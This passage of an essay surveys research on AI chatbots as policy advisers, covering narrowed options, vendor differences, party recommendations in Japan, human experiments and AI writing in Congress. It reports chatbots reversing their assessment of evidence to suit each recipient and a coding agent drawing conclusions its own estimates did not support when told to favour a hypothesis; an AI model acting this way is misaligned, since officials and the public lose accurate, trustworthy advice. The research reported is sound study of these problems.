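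The paper's appendices make it less clear that this is a bias against unions. Other commenters rarely agree with unions either. When the researchers compared union points with human points from other drafts by the same agency, they agreed 14 per cent of the time, compared with 23 to 36 per cent for other groups. The researchers conclude that the models favour the median commenter's position. The models also reproduced each group's points roughly in proportion to how many the group had made, so they did not leave unions out. They argued both sides on a third of the union points they addressed, about twice as often as for other groups. Arguing both sides lowers the agreement score, but a minister might find it useful.

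An adviser that takes the median commenter's side can still narrow the range of ideas, because different groups bring different concerns. Across all the comments, industry wrote mostly about costs, law firms mostly about legal authority, and unions most often about safety. In the test, about three quarters of the union points concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models' points. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, since it listed industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts for the models to consider, but not unions.

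At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. DOCKETBench tests whether models can predict what people will write, so it doesn't measure how well they analyse comments they are given. The test is closer to an official asking a model for a quick idea of the likely objections before anybody has been consulted.

### Imitating the public

A government could also ask a model to imitate voters, as a cheap substitute for a poll. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested this against choices that 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil made between pairs of policy proposals. They gave three families of open models a description of each person, usually including the person's position on a left-right scale, and asked which proposal that person would choose.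 They then used the choices to place real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar preferences are close together.

The simulated people were clustered in a small part of the map, and the variance of their positions was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of that among real people. Because variance is an average of squared distances, a typical simulated person was about 6 to 32 per cent as far from the centre as a typical real person. A minister who tested a policy on these simulated people would see far less disagreement than among voters.

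Some of this compression is unavoidable, because a program given only a person's background and politics has no basis for answering differently for two people who share them. But the models also predicted individuals badly. In Chilean choices that the researchers held back for testing, the models matched the real person's choice 53 to 61 per cent of the time. Picking the proposal that was more popular with other people was right 68 per cent of the time. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 per cent of the models' choices.

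The researchers then told one model that the ends of the left-right scale meant extreme left and extreme right. Its simulated public split between left and right over the proposals more realistically, but the simulated people's views were still far too uniform. A simulation can therefore have a realistic-looking left and right but leave out most of the variety within each side.

### How much the choice of model matters

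If models lean in different ways, offices that use different models will at least disagree with each other. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok read a Biden-era rule on which countries could use the most powerful American AI systems. All three identified it as a national security document. When the researchers gave them a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, but Grok still treated the rule primarily as an export control document. A minister who relied on Grok might never learn about the audits, which she could object to or copy.

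The example comes from a larger study, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). Six models scored AI laws and policies on five goals: national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Grok gave a single goal more than 80 per cent of the total weight over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy. Google's Gemini sometimes resembled Grok. Both gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restrains large online platforms, 100 out of 100 for competition and almost nothing for industrial policy.

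It is less clear that the broader readings were better. Carvão and colleagues compared the chatbots with their own program, which measures how closely passages of a document resemble a description of each goal. Most of its scores fall between 40 and 65, so it finds several goals in almost any document, and it doesn't distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it. The Digital Markets Act is mainly a competition law, so a narrower reading of it may be accurate. The researchers also used only one form of prompt. Their ranking of the models is uncertain too, since the full study groups the Chinese model Kimi with ChatGPT and Claude, while the shorter article groups it with Grok.

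Models also give different advice on foreign policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested models on 400 scenarios written by scholars of international relations. Its paper, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, reports that some models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation in a crisis. A foreign ministry that switched suppliers could therefore receive more aggressive advice even if nobody had decided on a tougher policy.

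All the models favoured cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain. They were also all more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. So governments using the same model would not all get the same advice. In a confrontation between Britain and Russia, for example, the same model might advise Britain to escalate and Russia to hold back.

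CSIS regards the preference for cooperation as a bias that may not suit an era of great-power rivalry, but someone who thinks governments cooperate too little would regard it as good advice. The difference between countries is harder to defend if nothing in the scenario justifies it. The accompanying technical paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, appeared in March 2025, so the results cover models that are now several generations old.

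### One party favoured on the left

In February 2026 Japan held a snap general election, and newspapers reported that voters were turning to chatbots for advice. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each profile gave a gender, a region and whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside, and most added an opinion on one issue. The model had to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties.

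The voter's stated opinion mattered far more than anything else about them. Support for changing the constitution raised the chance that a model would recommend the governing Liberal Democratic Party by 50 to 68 percentage points. Opposition raised the chance that it would recommend the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 points. All five models favoured the Communists for voters with left-leaning views, even though on every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one. The Social Democrats usually did, and the Reiwa party often did.

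Miyazaki and Hall attribute this mainly to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party's website is fully open and includes its newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks much like an ordinary news site. Japan's big newspapers block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Party websites were the main source for 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers for 13 per cent.

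Their other results make this doubtful as a full explanation. The version of Grok that searched only the web relied mostly on national newspapers, yet the effect of opposing constitutional change was largest in the Grok models. When the researchers repeated the test after the election with web search turned off, the preference for the Communists persisted in all four of the original models they retested, though it weakened considerably in two. It also appeared in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with or without search. The party's open website may have influenced the models' training text as well as their searches, but the companies do not publish enough about that text for anyone to check.

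A minister faces a similar risk when several policies fit her aims. If she wants cheaper housing and less inequality, for example, her options might include rent control, state housebuilding and a land tax. If models associate those aims most strongly with rent control, she could consult three companies' chatbots and get the same recommendation from each. The Japanese prompts exaggerate this risk because they made the models choose a single party.

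### Left-right tests

Much of the earlier research used political quizzes to place models on a left-right scale. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* summarises several of these tests. David Rozado gave eleven quizzes to 24 models in 2024 and found that most answered to the left of centre. In 2025 he combined four methods into a single ranking of models. The testing company Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to leading models that year and found them all left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

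The Romanian paper criticises such quizzes as disconnected from legislators' work. The quizzes were designed for people, and a minister rarely asks a chatbot whether it agrees with a slogan. The results can also depend on the language of the question. In Japan, when a profile contained no political opinion, three of the five models recommended the conservative Liberal Democrats more than any other party. A lean measured in American politics may therefore not carry over to other countries.

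In a more practical test, the Romanian researchers gave six models 15 changes to the law and asked for the official reasons behind them. The best three models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the official explanations. The models did well on standard legislation, such as laws that put European directives into effect, but invented plausible reasons for proposals that arose from particular local politics. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the context is a greater danger to legislators than a stable ideological lean. The evidence that such ignorance is a danger is convincing, although 15 laws is a small sample. The comparison with ideology is weaker, because a model asked to guess the government's reasons has little opportunity to show its own leanings.

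Miyazaki and Hall note that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly committed to political neutrality. Achieving it would correct a steady lean to one side, but not the shortage of outright opposition.

### Answers that suit the reader

Sycophancy, unlike a fixed lean, changes a model's answer to suit the user. AlgorithmWatch tested for this using requests like those an official might write. In one prompt, a policy analyst asked a chatbot to draft replies to two emails about a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. In the first email, the office of Saskia Esken, a politician in Germany's centre-left SPD, favoured strong regulation to stop big companies entrenching their power. In the second, the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU worried that heavy regulation would favour companies that could afford lawyers. Both offices wanted an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties.

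The chatbot's answer to Esken's office was that the case for strong regulation was "better supported", while its answer to Merz's office was that the case for caution was better supported. Both answers expressed medium confidence, although at most one could be right. If the two offices had met, each could have cited an apparently neutral assessment of the evidence that supported its side.

This prompt gave the chatbot several reasons to tailor its replies. The instructions were to give each recipient the most helpful answer, and the emails came from different parties and expressed opposite concerns. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that a party's name alone would cause it. But real requests also reveal what the sender wants, and guidance for officials often recommends adding context such as the name of the minister they are briefing. Asking for an evidence-based answer did not prevent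 the reversal.

In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked a chatbot to rate an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power, and changed only the organisation named as its source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to KOF, an economic research institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The chatbot explained that such a position was "highly implausible" for the foundation.

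The chatbot was asked to rate the argument, which was the same in both cases, though it was right to suspect the attribution, which AlgorithmWatch had made up. It also marked down an argument for restraint in public spending because it supposedly came from the SPD. AlgorithmWatch calls this tendency coherence bias and points out that many people would reason the other way. If even an opponent of nuclear power accepts the case for it, the case may be unusually strong.

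This could matter a good deal for new ideas, because policy often changes when someone breaks with their own side. James Callaghan's 1976 speech against trying to spend the country's way out of a recession was remarkable because he was a Labour prime minister. A chatbot with coherence bias might have advised a minister to take the speech less seriously for that reason, and such advice would tend to keep each party to its usual ideas.

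AlgorithmWatch describes these tests as small-scale and doesn't estimate how often such shifts occur. Similar changes to a prompt sometimes didn't cause a shift, and in some cases the chatbot recognised that the user wanted support for an existing view. The tests show that a chatbot can reverse its assessment of evidence to suit the reader, which is enough to make a single answer unreliable, but not that it usually does.

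### Different conclusions from the same material

If a chatbot does tailor its advice, each office hears a narrower range of ideas while the offices continue to differ from one another, as in the formal model of an adviser that aims to please. This makes the narrowing hard to measure. A researcher who pooled the advice given to the SPD and the CDU would count two positions whether the chatbot gave each party both sides of a question or only its own. Tests that measure variety across many answers can therefore show a wide range of advice even when each party gets only the views it already holds.

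The continuing disagreement has some value, because the parties will still propose different policies and voters will still have a choice. But each party will have heard less of the case against its own policy before committing to it. An opponent will eventually make that case in parliament, when changing course is more embarrassing.

Tailoring advice to each politician may also preserve fewer differences than it seems to. In the Japanese test, left-leaning opinions made every model more likely to recommend the Communists, even though other left-wing parties held the same positions. If chatbots respond to politicians in this way, a social democrat and a communist might get much the same advice, while a conservative would get different advice. The range of advice across offices would then depend on how many kinds of politician the chatbots distinguish.

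When models write as different groups, their arguments may vary less than their conclusions. Spangher and colleagues repeated their test with models instructed to write as a particular group, such as a union, an industry body or an ordinary citizen. The instructions changed which side the models took. GPT-5 agreed with 76 per cent of union points when it wrote as a government body and 51 per cent when it wrote as a citizen. But a model writing as a given group was barely more likely to make the points that group had actually made than those of any other group.

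Giving the model information helped more than giving it instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-5 facts that people had cited in comments on other drafts, the share of its points that matched a real one rose from 18 to 25 per cent. A party office that asks a chatbot for the union's view of a factory safety rule may therefore get a confident argument for the union's side that includes little of what the workers would have told the office.

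## Studies of people who work with AI

A chatbot's narrow advice affects policy only if it shapes what its readers think, write or decide. An official who already has ten ideas about housing may ignore the chatbot's list, while an official with none may paste it into a memo. Researchers have mostly studied this influence by giving some people an AI system and others a different one or none, then comparing what they produce.

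### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. The rest could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence ideas to start from, some for one idea and others for up to five, and most did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

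Readers rated stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI as 8 per cent more novel than stories by writers without AI. They also rated them 9 per cent more useful, which roughly meant publishable and suited to their audience. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test, while the most creative writers gained little.

The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to score, from 0 to 100, how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, about 11 per cent of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group without AI. Access to five ideas raised it by about 9 per cent of that range.

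So each writer had a good reason to use AI, even though the collection became less varied. The housing ministers of Northland and Southland were in the same position when they both consulted the same adviser. But the effect on the stories was modest. The writers also had only a topic, a length and an audience to work from, whereas an official usually starts with a file of documents about a particular problem.

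Some later evidence points the other way. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and adapt, people who made images with AI contributed more novel ideas than people who didn't. Task difficulty may also matter. According to a review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, an AI partner made people more creative on simple tasks by inspiring them, but less creative on complex ones because they fixated on its suggestions. Most policy problems are closer to the complex tasks.

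### How suggestions change what people write about

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant's ideas get into a person's text. They analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote a short essay on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The experimenters had instructed the assistant to favour social media for some writers and criticise it for others.

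Writers with the assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they spent time judging its suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic would appear in the essay. For example, if one writer in ten would otherwise have mentioned bullying, about three in ten would mention it after seeing such a suggestion. Suggestions also affected the text that people typed themselves, where the odds were 1.65 times as high.

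These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions depended partly on what the writer had already typed. Someone writing about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two assistants is more convincing, because the experimenters assigned writers to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about making connections around the world.

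Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions. Most felt in control because they could reject any suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted the assistant's criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. That writer's range of ideas grew, even if the same suggestions made many people's essays more alike. People who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined the topic.

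A speechwriter whose word processor suggests the next sentence is in a similar position, whereas an aide who asks a chatbot for comments on a finished draft has at least thought about the subject first. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant may have had more influence than an ordinary one because it had a strong opinion and interrupted often. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals is becoming less varied in style, but this can happen without any loss of ideas.

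### Political opinions and city budgets

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining budget between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants then discussed their plan with a chatbot and revised it. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

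Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7. They gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These are large changes after an average of about five messages, and they went against the usual priorities of the participants' own parties.

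Only 54 per cent of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias. Those who did seemed to be influenced just as much as those who didn't, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. All three versions of the chatbot used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things, so an adviser can change a decision through emphasis alone. The conservative version, for example, talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices.

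Fisher and colleagues also asked participants for their opinions on deliberately obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. The biased chatbots moved these opinions too, though not in every group. A minister with a settled view would probably move less. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and the budget had four fixed headings, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a chatbot adds policy ideas or removes them.

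A chatbot can make people's decisions more alike even without a secret instruction to be partisan. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which contains the simple model of two people who consult one AI, also reports an experiment with 1,500 participants. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. The AI's tone favoured the user's initial inclination in all 30, yet the AI brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

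This experiment is better evidence than the work on partisan chatbots that a shared adviser can narrow the range of decisions across offices, because nobody had to bias the AI first. It also suggests that an AI can flatter people in tone without telling them what they want to hear. By contrast, South Korean politicians who asked Gemini about a cabinet meeting got answers that suited their own side, but they were looking for support in a public dispute. The convergence in the experiment may have been an improvement if the AI's advice was good.

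### Moral discussions and support for new policies

Advice can also change the values by which people judge a policy. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from rules, on the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. The other was utilitarian and argued for whatever would do the most good overall.

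People's moral views moved toward those of the chatbot they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they favored rules and by 0.98 in how much they favored overall benefit. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Influence on leaders matters more when it lasts for weeks, because a policy can take months to prepare.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans considered the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots or without AI, then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory military service and government surveillance. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which in turn was associated with less support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for any of the 11. The estimated reductions in support ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on the rating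 scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy, perhaps because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what they will be.

The chatbots had not discussed these policies, and the policies did not all come from one side of politics. An adviser with a rule-based leaning might therefore make leaders more cautious about change in general, which a test for left-right bias would miss. The policy estimates are less certain than the change in moral views because they cover only the part of the chatbot's effect that a statistical model attributes to people's moral inclinations, and the experiment did not vary those inclinations independently. The results also may not carry over to ministers, few of whom will discuss 20 dilemmas in a row with a chatbot that always argues from one moral theory.

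### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it among 236 US Army cadets at West Point in *What is Human in Judgment?* The cadets had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

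In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

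Both groups also failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as aversion to algorithms. But the number of trials roughly equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. That would exaggerate how much the groups distrusted the AI.

The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did. But the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

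A minister can't check a list of policy options as easily as a cadet can check the shape of a wing. The experiment also tested only whether people follow a wrong recommendation, not whether they overlook something because the machine didn't mention it. A minister who is good at rejecting bad suggestions could still miss a policy idea that an AI adviser leaves out.

### AI systems that do the whole analysis

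A person made the final decision in the experiments with people, but Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI systems do a policy analyst's task without human help. The task came from an earlier project in which 73 teams of researchers used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the data and the question to Claude Code and Codex, systems from Anthropic and OpenAI that can write and run programs. Each system worked through the task 20 times, from the research plan to the written conclusion, with no memory of its earlier attempts.

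The researchers compared these attempts with 20 of the human teams, picked at random. They recorded 174 choices an analysis could involve, such as which countries to include or which statistical method to use. To measure how alike two analyses were, they divided the number of choices the analyses shared by the number that appeared in either one. If one analysis included choices A, B and C and another included B, C and D, the overlap would be two out of four, or 0.5.

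| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or attempt | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Median overlap between two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Same conclusion when told to favour it | not tested | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code produced about three times as many estimates as the human teams, and its analyses were about as varied as theirs. Codex matched the human teams in the number of estimates, but its analyses overlapped considerably more than theirs, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe it as matching human diversity too. Both systems also chose from a narrower set of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 attempts and one of Codex's.

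Despite these differences, the systems' estimates of the effect were broadly similar to the human teams', and most people and most AI attempts concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis. So on this question, replacing 20 human teams with 20 runs of Claude Code would have reduced the variety of methods only slightly, while replacing them with Codex would have reduced it more.

The instructions posed a greater danger. When the researchers told the systems to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 attempts, up from two, even though its estimates barely changed. It also became less likely to decide in advance what would count as support. Codex's conclusions changed much less. Telling the systems only that they believed immigration reduces support had little effect on either system's conclusions.

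A minister who asks for evidence in favour of her policy could therefore get a confident conclusion that the accompanying numbers don't support. Human analysts may also overstate their conclusions under pressure, but the human teams received no equivalent instruction.

The study covers only one question, and the researchers supplied both the question and the data. The systems could also search the web, where the human teams' results were already public. Much of the narrowing in policy advice may happen earlier, when someone decides which policies are worth analysing. For example, 20 very different analyses of rent control would still leave out housing cooperatives.

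### AI writing in the US Congress

Research on real politics has so far found much less influence than the experiments did. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker collected the full text of every bill since January 2023, along with the Congressional Record, which contains members' speeches and other statements. He ran all of it through Pangram, the detection program that *Die Zeit* used on Karsten Wildberger's speeches.

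Pangram classified a quarter of recent documents in the Congressional Record as AI-generated. Most of those were probably not very important. AI had written most of the text in about 26 per cent of "extensions of remarks", which are written additions to the Record that are often tributes or congratulations, but in only about 3 per cent of floor speeches. AI use was much higher in the House than in the Senate.

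Decker had Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was on economic policy, social policy, spending, the scope of the federal government, and partisanship. The ratings agreed well with an established measure of legislators' ideology. AI-written texts were more socially progressive than others, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties, even after he allowed for each member's own politics. The difference was smaller for bills, and it came from resolutions, many of which are symbolic, rather than from substantive legislation. Members who used AI did not introduce more bills, once he allowed for how many they had introduced before.

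Decker suspects that the progressive lean reflects the chatbots' writing style and the kinds of text members choose to write with AI. His results are preliminary, and he has already withdrawn the finding that staff carry their AI habits from office to office, after discovering an error in his analysis.

The absence of any change in substantive bills is still useful evidence, because it comes from real legislators over about three years. But Pangram only detects AI wording, so the method could miss many ideas that came from AI. If a senator gets a proposal from ChatGPT and a congressional staff lawyer drafts the bill, the text will look human-written. This could happen often, because such lawyers write much of the text of bills.

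The ratings also measure how far a bill leans left or right, not how many different policies Congress considers. Suppose half of all housing bills proposed vouchers and half proposed tax credits, and then AI led every member to propose vouchers. If both policies had the same ideological score, the average rating would stay the same even though the number of options fell from two to one.

A reader who works on AI in legislatures at the POPVOX Foundation pointed out that bill counts also leave out government oversight and the quality of legislation. The study does not cover the executive branch, where officials often draft the options before a minister sees them. It could also miss slow effects, such as a generation of staff learning about health policy mainly from chatbots. Monetarism took decades to spread from economists to the British government, so three years may be too short to detect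 a change in what legislators believe.

### Why Congress looks different from the experiments

The experiments and the congressional record may be consistent with each other. Most of the AI-written text in the Record is ceremonial, and members who described their own use of chatbots mainly mentioned using them for facts and clerical work. If members rarely ask AI which policy to propose, their bills will not change much, however persuasive the chatbots are.

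Prior commitments probably matter too. A Republican who has promised voters lower taxes cannot easily propose higher ones, whatever a chatbot recommends, whereas someone who has never heard of covenant marriage can quickly change their mind about it without consequences. Party leaders, donors and interest groups also influence bills, but they had no part in the experiments. Expertise may also offer some protection, since the trained cadets accepted fewer wrong answers than the public did.

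Staff can also correct an AI adviser's influence before it reaches a final policy. Suppose a chatbot moves a draft budget for education by 5.7 percentage points, as one did for Democrats in Fisher and colleagues' study. If three people then review the draft and each undoes half of the remaining shift, 0.7 points will be left. If all three ask the same chatbot whether the draft is sensible, they may undo none of it.

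Influence is therefore most likely where these protections are weak. Parties have settled positions on abortion and income tax, but seldom on the details of a fisheries licence or a building standard. On such subjects a legislator may know no more than the participants in an experiment, and a single aide may handle the whole question. Decker's averages would not show a change that affected only a few obscure bills.

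None of these studies tested heads of government or their senior advisers. The West Point cadets have the most similar training and the members of Congress the most similar jobs, but Decker observed the members' texts without controlling who used AI. Leaders have more experience and staff than most participants in the experiments, which should make them harder to influence. But they also have less time and must decide on many subjects they know little about. A government could run a fairer test by randomly assigning some policy teams to list their options before consulting a chatbot and others to consult it first, then comparing which ideas reach the minister.

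## Whether AI advice can be arranged to widen the range

In February 2026, the Kansas House of Representatives voted on 113 bills in two days. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic member who distrusts chatbots, thinks many of her colleagues use them "because they have no other choice", according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). A legislator who gave up her chatbot at such a busy time would probably vote as her party's leaders suggested or rely on the first lobbyist to reach her, since she would be unlikely to get a panel of experts instead.

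### Offices with little advice to lose

The case that AI widens political choice is strongest where leaders have few other advisers. South Dakota has the smallest state legislative staff in the country, as Hult reports in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (2026). When a colleague of Senator Amber Hulse proposed making it a crime not to contact the authorities about a suicide threat, other senators asked her to find out what the law was in other states. She had two days, and used AI summaries to work out where to look. Her colleague used her research to amend his bill, which eventually failed. Hulse said that without AI she would have had to look up every state's code by hand.

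If every legislator did the same, states might copy each other more and the range of policy ideas across offices could shrink, but they would at least be copying laws that already had a track record.

Small countries have a similar problem at international talks. Attendance at the annual UN climate conference rose from 30,372 in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, and the number of official documents grew by 27 per cent, according to UN Today. BMZ Digital.Global's *Small delegations, big impact* describes NegotiateCOP, a tool German ministries built to help smaller delegations prepare. It could help countries such as El Salvador and Ivory Coast, according to PBS's *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*. GIZ, Germany's development agency, made a similar app for negotiations on a plastics treaty.

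A delegation of four people that can't read the papers may follow a larger ally. If a tool helps the delegation find proposals that suit it, the range of ideas widens both within the delegation and across the conference. But small delegations would be reading the papers through software from Germany, which also negotiates at these conferences, and even software designed in good faith has to select which passages to show.

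Smaller states may soon use AI for everyday administration as well. Monaco, which has fewer than 40,000 residents, plans to give its public employees an AI assistant from 2027 (Brodie, *AI assistant planned for every government employee in Monaco by 2027*, 2026).

A leader surrounded by loyalists could benefit even more. Philip IV had nobody near him who would say that his favourite, the Count-Duke of Olivares, was wrong. With a chatbot, he could have asked in private for the case against Olivares, and nobody would have lost a post for supplying it. The chatbot could then have argued for Olivares, or for a third position.

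### A memo on attacking Iran

Alex de Waal, a conflict researcher at Tufts University, tried something like this after the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026. For the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only public material from 26 February or earlier. The memo was to set out the possible outcomes of joining an attack that began with killing Iran's supreme leader.

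Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. It gave rapid political collapse in Iran a probability of 10 to 15 per cent, a prolonged regional war 40 to 50 per cent, and a stalemate that strengthened hardliners 35 to 45 per cent. It treated a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as speculative. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and it explained where American and Israeli aims would diverge. The memo would have given a president whose advisers all favoured the attack a serious argument against it.

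One memo is still weak evidence that AI would have improved the president's advice. De Waal wrote the prompt after the attack, when he had a better idea of which questions mattered, and he asked about risks and retaliation. A request for the advantages of striking quickly might have produced an equally fluent case for war. He checked that every source dated from before the cut-off, but a model can use information it doesn't cite. Nobody can tell from a single run whether the warning about the strait would appear in nearly every memo or only in some.

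De Waal also couldn't compare the chatbot's memo with a human one, since he doesn't know what Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, told Trump. The chatbot's memo drew on public material, so human experts had probably already made many of the same points. If so, the chatbot would have contributed by bringing their views to a president who wasn't listening to them, which would help only if he asked it for advice.

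The memo's closing sentence listed alternatives to the attack: covert sabotage, commitments to deter attacks on Israel, sanctions and Gulf security arrangements. It did not include negotiation with Iran. De Waal had asked about the outcomes of one option, so the memo covered that option in detail and gave the others a few words each.

### Asking for more options

The easiest remedy is for leaders to change what they ask. A leader can ask for five rival courses of action, with the best case for each and the people who would oppose it, rather than asking what would happen if she joined an attack. This should help with the shortage of outright opposition in chatbots' feedback on draft regulations. Some ideas will still be missing, as alternative economic systems were from the longer lists in Peter and colleagues' climate experiment.

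Asking a model the same question repeatedly can bring out ideas it mentions occasionally, but is much less likely to bring out those it almost never mentions. If an idea appears in 10 per cent of answers, at least one of 20 independent answers has an 88 per cent chance of including it ($1-0.9^{20}$). If post-training has cut the rate to 0.5 per cent, as in a similar calculation for landlord reform, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

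Rewording a prompt should help more than repeating it. AlgorithmWatch cites and supports advice in German federal guidelines and in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Using Large Language Models responsibly in the civil service* (2025) that officials should try several prompts for any question. An official could ask for an assessment of AI regulation once for a minister who supports it and once for a minister who opposes it. If the two assessments reach opposite conclusions about the evidence, as happened when AlgorithmWatch changed the recipient, she knows not to rely on either.

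Some legislators repeat their questions to look for agreement rather than a wider range of ideas. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, runs his draft bills through Grok. He told Hult that if nine out of ten answers are very similar, "you know it's doing its job". Agreement of this kind mostly measures how likely the model is to give that answer. The one answer that differs is more useful to someone looking for a wider range.

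Asking an AI adviser for rival options takes little more than reading time, and any official can do it alone. It does less to widen the range of ideas across offices. If a government gives all its departments the same template for these requests, each department will get a longer list of options, but the lists may be nearly identical.

### Several models, or a model of one's own

*Prompting Guidance*, from Britain's environment department, Defra, advises staff who build software to consult different suppliers' models for varied perspectives. The benefit depends on how often the models leave out the same ideas. Suppose each of two models omits a good idea 60 per cent of the time. If their omissions are unrelated, both will omit it 36 per cent of the time ($0.6^2$), so using both raises the chance of seeing the idea from 40 to 64 per cent. If their omissions have a correlation of 0.5, both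 will omit it 48 per cent of the time, and the chance of seeing it rises only to 52 per cent.

The tests of model output suggest that such correlations can be substantial, though nobody has measured them for policy options. A second model is still useful when the first gives a narrow interpretation of a document, as Grok did with the rule on exporting AI systems. A ministry that uses two models must pay for both, check the security of both, and have someone reconcile their answers. Smaller suppliers would welcome this arrangement, but large ones have little reason to make it easy.

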